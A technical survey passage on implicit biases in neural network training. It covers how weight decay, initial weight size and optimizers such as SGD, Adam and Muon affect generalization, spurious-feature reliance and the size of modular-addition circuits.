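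In the last stage, the amplitudes settle and the preferred directions move slowly enough for nearby neurons to catch up with them. This stage began around step 16,000, and by step 80,000 the active neurons had condensed into tight groups. The network's output had also moved close to the true function, with a late drop in test error like that in grokking. The same network without weight decay fitted the points just as quickly but did not condense. A network with small initial weights and no weight decay did condense, but it took longer to fit the data.

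Xu and colleagues proved parts of this account for two-layer ReLU networks that take a single number as input. Very wide networks fit their data before the kernel changes much. Early in the second stage, the error grows as the kernel shrinks if each neuron stays active on the same examples and a few other conditions hold. In the last stage, neurons that are already close to a preferred direction converge to it exponentially if that direction moves slowly enough and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large. The theorems don't guarantee that training reaches these conditions or that the neurons settle on the right directions. In further experiments, the networks ended with more directions than the true function needed.

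For transformers, the evidence is observational. Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer twice on the four-operation task, with both (3, 4) and (4, 3) missing. Both runs used the same data and initial weights ($\gamma = 0.48$), but one had no weight decay and the other a decay of 0.8. With decay, the weights shrank and aligned, and accuracy on the missing pairs was much higher. This comparison doesn't show that the alignment caused the better accuracy, because decay could have produced each separately.

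### Initial weights in language models

If weight decay can undo a large start, initial size should matter less when decay is strong. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, have data that fit this. They trained language models with 180 million parameters on 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks:

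| $\gamma$ | No decay | Decay 0.1 | Decay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| 0.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 35.2 |

At a decay of 1, the initial size made almost no difference, and the models ended with similar weight norms. Stronger decay helped at every initial size.

In their larger models, they changed both settings at once. With 0.9 billion parameters, moving from $\gamma = 0.5$ and a decay of 0.1 to $\gamma = 1$ and a decay of 1 raised the fine-tuned model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 21.8 to 40.2. Before fine-tuning, the scores were nearly the same, at 1.9 and 2.4. With 2.4 billion parameters, training was unstable at $\gamma = 1$, so they used 0.58, and the score rose from 52.8 to 63.8. Given the results for the small models, stronger decay probably accounts for most of these gains.

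Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, compared initial weight sizes more directly. Moving from $\gamma = 0.5$ to $\gamma = 1$ lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. They attributed much of the difference to the architecture. Normalization layers add a small constant before dividing by the size of the signal, and with small weights the constant was larger than the signal's variance. Reducing the constant and adding gates to the attention layers restored the benefit. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 made the loss worse because each layer then barely changed its input at the start of training.

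Hang and colleagues interpret the benefit as a preference for reasoning over memorizing. But with these changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved from 8.8 to 13.0 on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. Smaller initial weights may therefore make a language model better at both reasoning and recall. Neither paper identified competing mechanisms in its models.

### When the simpler mechanism generalizes worse

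Initial weights can also favor a simple mechanism that fails on new inputs. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. The training data came in the same order in every run, and only the random initial weights differed. All the networks learned to sort these lists, but some did not need their second attention layer, while others failed completely without it.

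The networks that needed both layers also sorted lists longer than those in training almost perfectly, unlike the simpler ones. Longer lists contain more numbers that are close together, and the simpler networks could not sort runs of consecutive numbers even at the training length. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler networks did better on longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer training toward either sorting mechanism by changing the relative size of the initial weights in different layers, but the better mechanism depended on the task.

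## What gradient descent, Adam and Muon each prefer

The optimizer can determine which features a network relies on, even when the data and starting weights stay the same. Researchers understand this effect best for linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results.

Take one training example with two features, one of strength 10 and one of strength 1, and require a margin of 1:

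$$10\,w_1 + w_2 = 1 .$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the ordinary weight norm, is $(10/101,\ 1/101)$, and the strong feature then supplies $100/101$ of the margin, or about 99%. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the weights. The pair with the smallest ℓ∞ norm is $(1/11,\ 1/11)$, and the strong feature then supplies $10/11$ of the margin, or about 91%.

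If the weights start at zero, gradient descent moves in the direction of the first pair, because the gradient for $w_1$ is always ten times the gradient for $w_2$. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so both weights grow equally fast and move in the direction of the second pair.

The two classifiers can disagree on a new input. Suppose the strong feature is −0.5 and the weak one is 1. Gradient descent's classifier gives a score of $(-5+1)/101$, which is negative, like the strong feature. Adam's gives $(-0.5+1)/11$, which is positive, like the weak feature. Which classifier is correct depends on which feature determines the label.

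### The margin theorems

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, study a family of update rules that covers both cases. At each step, the rule picks the update $\Delta$ that lowers the loss fastest among all updates whose norm is at most 1:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 1} \langle G_t, \Delta\rangle .$$

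Here $W$ is the matrix of weights, $G_t$ is the gradient, and $\langle G_t,\Delta\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. With the ℓ2 norm, the best update points along the gradient. With the ℓ∞ norm, the best update is the sign of each gradient entry. This rule is called sign descent, and Adam resembles it. Fan and colleagues proved that the classifier approaches the largest possible margin relative to the same norm, so the norm that limits each step also determines which solution training approaches.

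Muon belongs to this family too, in an idealized form. Any matrix can be split into components, each of which pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs:

$$G = \sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top} = U S V^{\top}.$$

The positive numbers $s_k$, called singular values, are the strengths of the components. Muon aims to set them all to 1:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^{\top} .$$

A gradient with strengths 10 and 1 thus becomes an update with strengths 1 and 1. Muon treats the components of a matrix much as Adam treats individual weights. Muon's matching norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value. If the training example is a matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal, the solution with the smallest spectral norm again gets 91% of its margin from the strong direction.

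Soudry and colleagues proved the result for gradient descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved it for Adam with two classes, and Fan and colleagues extended it to many classes and added the spectral case. All three theorems assume a linear model, data that the model can classify without error, a loss such as cross-entropy, no weight decay, and gradients computed on the full dataset. The other conditions differ:

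| Update | Norm for the margin | Further conditions | Gap to the largest margin after $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | small constant learning rate | about $1/\log t$ |
| Adam | ℓ∞ | no stability constant $\epsilon$, $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, no gradient entry of zero at the start, falling learning rate | about $t^{-1/3}$ |
| $UV^{\top}$, no momentum | spectral | falling learning rate | about $t^{-1/2}$ |

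The learning rate must fall slowly enough that the sum of the step sizes grows without limit, and the last two convergence rates are for the best schedules the theorems cover. At these rates, halving the gap takes about eight times as many steps with Adam, while with gradient descent it takes the square of the original number of steps. When several classifiers share the largest ℓ∞ margin, the theorem for Adam determines the margin but not the weights.

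Adam's preference for the ℓ∞ solution can depend on using full-dataset gradients. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives datasets on which Adam converges to the ℓ2 solution when it updates on one example at a time. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, reaches the ℓ∞ solution at any batch size.

With Adam, decoupled weight decay limits the size of the largest weight rather than the sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that if AdamW converges, it does so at a point that meets the conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. For example, if Adam's normalized step always has size 1, a weight stops growing when the shrinkage $\eta\lambda|w|$ equals the step $\eta$, which happens at $|w| = 1/\lambda$. Varma and colleagues trained with AdamW, so the ordinary weight norm may only approximate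 what weight decay penalized in their networks.

The theory is less informative for deep networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the existing theorem for a class of deep networks shows only that training approaches a point meeting the conditions for a largest margin. Many points may meet these conditions, and the theorem doesn't describe the features that the network learns.

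### When Adam and Muon start to act like gradient descent

Once the gradients are much smaller than Adam's stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, Adam divides every gradient entry by nearly the same number, so its updates point along the gradient. Adam with any positive $\epsilon$ therefore reaches the ℓ2 solution in the limit.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long Adam takes to shift toward the ℓ2 solution when $\epsilon$ is small. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$, which is about 340 for the usual $\epsilon$. But the classifier still has a nearly maximal ℓ∞ margin at that point, and getting appreciably closer to the ℓ2 solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. With a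 learning rate proportional to $1/t$, getting that close takes a number of steps that is exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

The second stage is slow because the weights are already large, so changing their direction takes a lot of movement, and small gradients move them very little. When their direction changes, test accuracy can rise or fall even though the model already answered every training example correctly, which resembles grokking or its reverse.

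Most runs probably stop long before this turn. If the loss is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, gradients shrink to $10^{-8}$ when $m$ is about 18. The rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues described can stop learning slightly sooner.

Muon has a similar second stage. Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly is expensive, so Muon divides the gradient by its overall size plus $10^{-7}$ and then applies a polynomial to the singular values five times:

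$$p(s) = 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5 .$$

Five rounds of Muon's polynomial bring most singular values close to 1. But when the gradient is much smaller than $10^{-7}$, its singular values remain tiny after Muon normalizes it. The polynomial then almost just multiplies by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply every singular value by about 485. Their ratios stay the same, so the update points along the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that Muon in this form ends at the same ℓ2 solution as gradient descent.

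For logistic loss, inputs of norm 1 and Muon's default constants without momentum, their theorem covers only learning rates below about $10^{-9}$. For the simpler loss $e^{-m}$, it allows about 0.001 at best. Their simulations with that loss showed the same drift at a learning rate of 0.05, so the theorem's limits are probably stricter than necessary.

Even before this stage, Muon's approximation does not match $UV^{\top}$ exactly. In an example from Wu and colleagues with directions of strengths 2 and 1, the strong direction supplies 80% of the margin in the gradient descent solution and 67% in the exact spectral solution. With Muon's five rounds and no stabilizing constant, their bounds on the weights imply a share between 53% and 60%. Muon can therefore rely on the weak direction more than the theorem for $UV^{\top}$ predicts.

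### Learning features one by one or together

The margin theorems describe the solution that training ends at. Optimizers also differ in the order in which they learn features, which can be seen in a deep linear network. This kind of network multiplies the input by two or more weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only linear functions, but because the matrices are multiplied together, each one affects how fast the others learn.

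Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare the two optimizers on such a network with two layers, building on earlier theory. The relation between inputs and targets splits into components with strengths $s_k$. Let $\sigma_k$ be the amount of component $k$ that the network has learned. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt} = 2\,\sigma_k\,(s_k - \sigma_k).$$

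The factor $\sigma_k$ appears because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the other layer's weights. While $\sigma_k$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2s_k$, so the network learns stronger components much earlier. With strengths of 10 and 1 and a starting value of 0.001 for both, the network has learned only 0.4% of the weak component when it has learned 99% of the strong one. The loss then stays nearly flat until the weak component has grown enough to reduce it noticeably.

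The simplified form of Muon, called Spectral GD, uses the exact $UV^{\top}$ and no momentum. It sets every component of the update to 1, so in each layer all unfinished components grow at the same constant speed. The product of the two layers then follows

$$\sigma_k = \min(t^2,\ s_k).$$

Under simplified Muon, the network starts learning both components together. It finishes the weak one at $t=1$, when it has learned only 10% of the strong one, and finishes the strong one at $t = \sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

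These formulas assume squared error, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and tiny starting weights that already line up with the components of the data. Under similar assumptions, Dragutinović and colleagues proved a matching result for a simplified attention layer, where gradient descent trains one head at a time and simplified Muon trains all the heads at once.

Both optimizers eventually train the deep linear network to compute the same function. The order in which a network learns features can change the result if training stops early, or if the network has several ways to fit the data and the features it learns first leave little error for others to correct.

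### Where Adam relies less on misleading features

A spurious feature is an input property that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that Adam relies on such features less than SGD does, because Adam also learns features that give a weaker signal.

The theoretical case uses points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends between the clusters. In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent turns every neuron toward the horizontal direction, so the network uses only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary is a straight line. Sign descent turns half of the neurons that push the output toward the right-hand class diagonally upward and the other half diagonally downward, so the network uses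 both coordinates and its boundary bends.

The upper and lower clusters pull a neuron in opposite vertical directions, and these pulls largely cancel, leaving a net vertical pull that is small compared with the horizontal pull. Gradient descent moves the neuron along each axis in proportion to the net pull, while sign descent takes a full step along each axis however small the pull is.

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights, a loss that simply rewards larger margins, and well-separated clusters of equal spread. For sign descent, it also requires small initial weights and a separation that is not too large. The boundary still bent in experiments with finite data, cross-entropy loss and the full Adam update. But Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, and small batches made Adam's boundary straighter.

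The gap was larger when a spurious feature changed between training and testing. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red patch on every 0 and a green patch on every 1 and 2. When they swapped the colors in the test images, the network trained with Adam classified 86% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the network trained with SGD. Both networks had been trained to the same loss.

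They then compared the optimizers on six other datasets. Every row of the table except the last gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and spurious feature on which the network is least accurate. The last row gives overall test accuracy.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Spurious feature | SGD (%) | Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | type of bird | land or water behind it | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
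| CelebA | hair color | gender | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | mention of a social group | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |
| Dominoes | car or truck | digit above the vehicle | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Boolean features | function of eight bits | one other bit | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |

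Adam scored higher on all six, but the evidence varies in strength. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the researchers tried several settings for Adam but took SGD's from earlier work. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was 11 points lower than Adam's, so its low worst-group score may partly reflect poor training overall. The MultiNLI result is more convincing, because the averages differed by less than 2 points while the worst-group scores differed by 13.

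For these first four datasets, Vasudeva and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Developers can do this only if they already have labels for the spurious feature.

On the Boolean dataset, they searched over learning rates for both optimizers and compared them at similar training loss. Adam led by 8 points with one common weight initialization but by less than 2 with PyTorch's default, so even here the comparison depends on the initial weights.

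The Dominoes result shows that a network can learn the intended feature but hardly use it. The network trained with Adam scored 14% on a choice between two classes, far worse than guessing, so it usually followed the digit when the digit conflicted with the vehicle. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 85% for Adam and 71% for SGD. Both networks therefore contained useful information about vehicles, and the one trained with Adam contained more.

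### A pixel that reverses the ranking

Dragutinović and colleagues tested a case in which the feature with the stronger signal could be the intended one. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit. A network could get every training image right either by recognizing the digit or by locating the pixel. They tested the network on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

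With the pixel at its default brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on images without the pixel. At the end of training, when digit and pixel conflicted, the SGD-trained network followed the digit more often, while the Muon-trained one followed the pixel more often. At higher pixel brightness, SGD's peak accuracy fell below Muon's.

They attribute the reversal to the order in which each optimizer learns the two features. A faint pixel gives a weaker signal than the digit, so SGD learns the digit first and relies on it most. Muon learns both together and gives the pixel more influence than SGD does. When the pixel is bright enough to be the stronger signal, SGD learns the pixel first, and Muon's more even learning helps it recognize the digit.

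The researchers chose the best learning rate for each optimizer from a sweep, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. Stopping time is a bigger concern, because they compared the optimizers at their peak accuracy on images without the pixel, and developers who don't know about the pixel could not choose that moment. But the preference on conflicting images also lasted through a run of 100 epochs, ten times the usual length. The optimizers' settings still differ in weight decay, which was 0.1 for Muon, while the paper lists none for SGD.

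Both networks still contained both features after training. A simple classifier fitted to the last hidden layer of either network could recover the digit or the pixel from the conflicting images. The optimizers had changed how much each feature influenced the answer, much as in the Dominoes experiment.

The reversal also occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. On conflicting images, SGD still did better when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. Models trained with any of the three optimizers were almost perfect on images without the pixel.

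### When the strongest signal is shared structure

In a second task, the strong signal comes from structure that many examples share. A linear network has seven input sources and seven output channels, loosely like a system that handles text, images and sound. Each source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must map each number to the same target vector for every combination of source and channel. Each source and channel has its own layer of weights, but all signals pass through one shared hidden layer.

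Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. The network can handle these 14 separately, or it can translate every source into a common internal code that also works for the other 35.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that a network trained with SGD learned the common code and gave correct answers on the untrained combinations. A network trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 trained combinations equally well but failed on most others. The first network's hidden layer had about four important components, as many as the task needs, while the second's had many more.

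A component that serves many combinations receives gradients from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than one that serves a single combination. Simplified Muon gives each component of the update the same strength, which removes this advantage. This experiment used exact $UV^{\top}$ updates without momentum, so it does not show that standard Muon would also memorize the combinations.

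### Which feature counts as dominant

Vasudeva and colleagues present SGD's preference as a weakness, while Dragutinović and colleagues show cases where it helps. Most of their results are consistent with SGD relying on whichever feature gives the strongest training signal. The colored patch, the single bit and the digit in Dominoes probably give stronger signals than the intended features, so SGD does worse. The handwritten digit gives a stronger signal than a faint pixel, and the common code gives a stronger signal than separate solutions, so SGD does better in those cases.

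The pixel experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, because the researchers changed the strength of one feature and kept the task the same. In the other experiments, nobody measured feature strength independently, so calling a feature dominant because SGD used it would make the explanation circular. A good test would measure how quickly a network learns each feature alone and use those speeds to predict which optimizer will do better when both are present.

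Both papers call SGD's preference a simplicity bias. In the deep linear network, simple means having few components, and in the plane it means having a straight boundary. A rule that is simple in either sense isn't necessarily one a person could describe briefly. The position of one pixel is easier to describe than the shape of a handwritten digit, yet SGD relied more on the shape when the pixel was faint.

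### Evidence from transformers and larger models

Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a small transformer to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of fixed size. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model then handled steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW. Adding weight decay to Muon did not help.

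However, SGD's advantage disappeared when training used cross-entropy instead of squared error, or when the transformer had layer normalization or MLP layers. Language models normally have all three. SGD also did worse when each attention head had fewer dimensions. The result shows that the optimizer can affect whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect SGD to have the same advantage in a language model.

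The largest models in these comparisons are two pretrained models that Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned: a 50-layer image network and BERT, an early language model from Google. They used BERT for the MultiNLI and CivilComments experiments. BERT's pretraining was the same for both optimizers, so these results apply only to fine-tuning.

Developers already use Muon to train much larger language models, such as DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test models of that size. They cite a 2026 study by Liu and others in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD, and other work in which models learned biographical facts that appeared with uneven frequency better with Muon than with Adam. Learning weak signals sooner could explain both results, and would help when the weak signal is a rare fact the model should know.

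SGD is also hard to use at this scale because training becomes unstable. For a large language model, the practical choice is usually between AdamW and Muon, but most of the experiments here compare only one of them with SGD. The few that include both Adam and Muon do not show a consistent difference between them. Models trained with either one relied on the faint pixel more than models trained with SGD did, and in the counting task, neither optimizer produced a model that learned the unseen step.

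## How the learning rule sets the size of a circuit

The networks in this section that generalize on modular addition all use the trigonometric rule, but the number of neurons that implement it depends on how each network was trained.

### How neurons add on a circle

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23 and worked out its computation neuron by neuron. As in Doshi and colleagues' network, each neuron's weights followed a single-frequency wave, with $\omega = 2\pi k/23$. The incoming weight for a number $a$ was proportional to $\cos(\omega a+\varphi)$, and the outgoing weight for a candidate answer $c$ was proportional to $\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)$. The phase $\varphi$ sets where the wave starts. It varied between neurons, but the outgoing phase was always twice the incoming one.

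To see why the phase doubles, suppose the neuron squares its summed input. (The trained network still answers perfectly when squaring replaces its ReLU.) Then

$$\big(\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi)\big)^2 = 2\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\big[1+\cos(\omega(a+b)+2\varphi)\big].$$

Multiplying this by the outgoing wave gives a term with $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, in which the phases cancel, and other terms that still depend on $\varphi$. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the other terms sum to zero across those neurons. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

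The factor with $a-b$ remains, and it produces smaller peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. For $3+10$, the network scores 13 highest, while 6 and 20 get peaks half as high.

### Which frequencies survive

The random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked all 29 possible frequencies in networks learning addition modulo 59. These networks represent each number by an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values. A frequency's signal is the squared size of its wave in the embeddings. Only three to five frequencies kept a sizable signal.

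Frequencies with a stronger initial signal survived more often. Across ten starting embeddings, each used in 50 runs, the correlation between initial signal and survival rate was 0.85. A frequency almost always survived when the researchers made its initial signal much stronger than the rest, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker.

Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank less, in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using both properties was right 83.8% of the time. However, 24 to 26 of the 29 frequencies die, so predicting that every frequency dies would do about as well unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

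More frequencies survived in larger embeddings and fewer under stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, all of them survived and the network did not generalize.

To describe the contest, Ding and colleagues first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These had so many coefficients that they overfitted the data and gave unstable predictions. A linear version worked better:

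$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j + b_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal of frequency $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the effect of frequency $j$ on it, which is negative if $j$ suppresses $i$ and positive if $j$ helps it grow. The fit stayed close even with most coefficients forced to zero, and both kinds of effect occurred. But the researchers fitted the coefficients to completed runs, using only the first 1,000 steps, so the equations describe the competition between frequencies but don't explain it.

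He and colleagues derived an explanation for single neurons, assuming squared activations, small initial weights and training on all pairs. Early in training, the frequencies inside a neuron do not affect one another. Each grows at a rate that depends on its own size and on how well its incoming and outgoing phases match. Once they match and the two layers are in balance, the size $\beta$ of the outgoing wave follows

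$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = 2p\,\beta^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the modulus. Suppose two frequencies start at sizes 1 and 0.8. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 2.9, and when the first reaches 100, the second is only at 3.8. A small head start is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron.

Weight decay adds a threshold. In Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, the corresponding equation for a frequency whose three sets of weights all have size $s$ is

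$$\frac{ds}{dt} = C s^2 - \lambda s ,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant, so the wave grows only if $s$ starts above $\lambda/C$. In their experiments, most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew had one strong frequency. Decay therefore affects how many neurons take part, as well as which frequencies they carry.

As in Doshi and colleagues' experiments, the amount of decay determined whether the network learned the wrong labels, which made up 10% of the training data here. Without decay, the network only memorized. It learned both the rule and the wrong labels at a decay of 0.0001, and only the rule at 0.0005. At 0.001, training failed.

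### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that training does not always push a neuron toward a single frequency. The proof concerns one ReLU neuron trained without weight decay on all pairs modulo a prime of at least 5.

In the counterexample, the neuron starts active for only one pair, and its output lowers the score of the correct answer. Gradient descent therefore reduces the neuron's input until it switches off. A ReLU neuron that is off for every input receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. In the symmetric case, the weights contain every frequency equally, about 9% each for a modulus of 23. Training from nearby starting points also fails to produce a single-frequency neuron, so a random start has some chance of this outcome, though the proof does not include an estimate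 of that chance. An appendix drafted by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case in which the neuron stays active but memorizes a single pair.

A single neuron can't solve modular addition, and the proof needs an activation that is exactly zero for negative inputs. The result therefore doesn't contradict the findings for wide networks, but it rules out a general law for individual neurons.

### Equalizing the learning signal

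Sager and colleagues measured how many neurons carry the finished rule. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31, using Adam with coupled weight decay. For each of the $n$ neurons in the first hidden layer, they took the norm $a_j$ of its outgoing weights and computed the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

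Multiplying this ratio by $n$ gives an effective neuron count. Four neurons with norms 2, 2, 2 and 2 have a ratio of 1 and an effective count of 4. With norms 4, 4, 0 and 0, the ratio is $64/(4\times 32) = 0.5$ and the effective count is 2. With norms 5, 1, 1 and 1, the effective count is about 2.3.

The standard network had an effective count of about 154 neurons out of 256. About 84 were nearly unused, with outgoing norms below a tenth of the average.

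The researchers then changed only the learning signal. A neuron's credit is the size of the gradient for its incoming weights. At every step, they rescaled each neuron's gradient to the layer's average size without changing its direction, then passed it to Adam. This credit equalization raised the effective count to about 254, while test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976.

The weight norm and the average margin barely changed (from 26.1 to 26.7 and from 5.0 to 5.2, respectively). By the standard of Varma and colleagues, the two circuits are almost equally efficient, so efficiency can't explain why one uses so many more neurons.

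Outgoing norms exaggerate how evenly computation is spread across neurons. Based on how much removing each neuron changes the correct answer's logit, the effective count rose from about 108 in the standard network to 205 in the equalized one. The equalized network also used more frequencies. Keeping only the eight strongest gave it 86% accuracy, compared with 97% for the standard network.

Both networks rely on the trigonometric rule, but it explained only 57% of the variation in the standard network's logits and 42% in the equalized network's. The fitted rule alone still classified every held-out pair correctly for both networks.

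The small circuit formed during the delay before generalization. The participation ratio was 0.997 when the standard network first fitted its training data and had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. Equalizing credit in a network that had already generalized reversed the change, raising the ratio above 0.95 within 300 epochs while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

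### When a neuron stays in use

Adam rescales the gradient and coupled decay together, so every neuron gets a step of roughly the same size. That step mostly lowers the loss if the neuron's gradient is ten times as large as its decay term, and mostly shrinks the weights if the gradient is a tenth as large as the decay term.

Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that does not come from the gradient. Besides coupled decay, that part can be Adam's stability constant $\epsilon$, if the gradients become tiny, or the decay of a trainable scale on each neuron. They tested all three by changing the gradient and the other term separately. The table gives participation ratios:

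| Term that competes with the gradient | Standard training | Gradients equalized | Only the other term rescaled | Both rescaled, ratio kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled decay | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Decay of a per-neuron scale | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The ratio between the two terms accounts for the whole effect of coupled decay and of the per-neuron scale, but only about half the effect of $\epsilon$.

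The form of weight decay matters a great deal. With AdamW, whose weight decay is decoupled, the ratio was already 0.91 without equalization, and equalization raised it only to 0.96.

### Why Nero was the exception

Sager and colleagues also replaced Adam with eight other optimizers. LARS, RMSProp, LAMB, Adafactor, Lion, Muon and Shampoo all produced small circuits, with participation ratios between 0.47 and 0.61. Nero, which rescales the gradient of each neuron separately, reached 0.99.

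Rescaling each neuron separately also mattered when the researchers equalized credit between groups of neurons. The ratio stayed near 0.60 with groups of eight or more, but rose to 0.75 with pairs and 0.99 with single neurons. Larger groups preserve the differences between their members, so neurons with little credit still lose out.

But the optimizer comparison does not isolate the effect of Nero's per-neuron normalization, because Nero was also the only one of the eight optimizers that ran without weight decay. Adam-mini also normalizes each neuron separately, yet it kept the circuit small when it ran with coupled decay. In that setup it rescales the gradient and the decay together, so their ratio stays the same. The missing decay may have contributed as much to Nero's large circuit as the normalization did.

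### Learning rules that only memorize

Networks memorized without generalizing under four learning rules: sign-SGD, two methods that send errors back through fixed random matrices (feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment), and an artificial rule that added a fixed random direction to the gradient. When the artificial rule instead used a new random direction at every step, the network did generalize.

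Once a network fits its data, weight decay normally removes weight that does not affect the training outputs. The researchers propose that a learning signal that isn't the true gradient can keep putting this weight back. At the end of training, the norm of this excess weight averaged between 5 and 9 for the learning rules that generalized and between 26 and 135 for those that memorized.

The two groups already differed at epoch 300, when every network had memorized and none had generalized. But among runs that used the same rule with different values of one setting, no single cutoff on the measure separated those that later generalized from those that didn't. The measure is consistent with the explanation but less useful for predicting whether a particular run will generalize.

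### Damage, pruning and transfer

The size of a circuit has practical consequences. Sager and colleagues compared the standard network with the fully equalized one:

| Test | Standard | Equalized |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction (1,410 from scratch) | 640 | 1,540 |
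| Epochs to learn multiplication (1,200 from scratch) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The larger circuit tolerates damage better because no small group of neurons does most of the computation. The smaller one is easier to prune because many of its neurons do almost nothing. Those idle neurons also help it learn subtraction, which combines the same frequencies differently. Removing them before switching to subtraction eliminated about two thirds of the standard network's advantage. Training on addition first made both networks slower to learn multiplication, which does not use the same frequencies.

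### Circuit size as evidence about a task

Sager and colleagues tested their condition in a language model with 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. With Adam and coupled decay, 24% of the units in its MLP layers were nearly unused. Balancing each unit's decay against its gradient cut this to 1.3% and slightly lowered the validation loss. With AdamW, 0.9% were nearly unused, and the loss was lower still. The condition holds beyond arithmetic, but large groups of nearly unused units may be uncommon in language models trained with AdamW. The researchers did not identify any circuits in this model.

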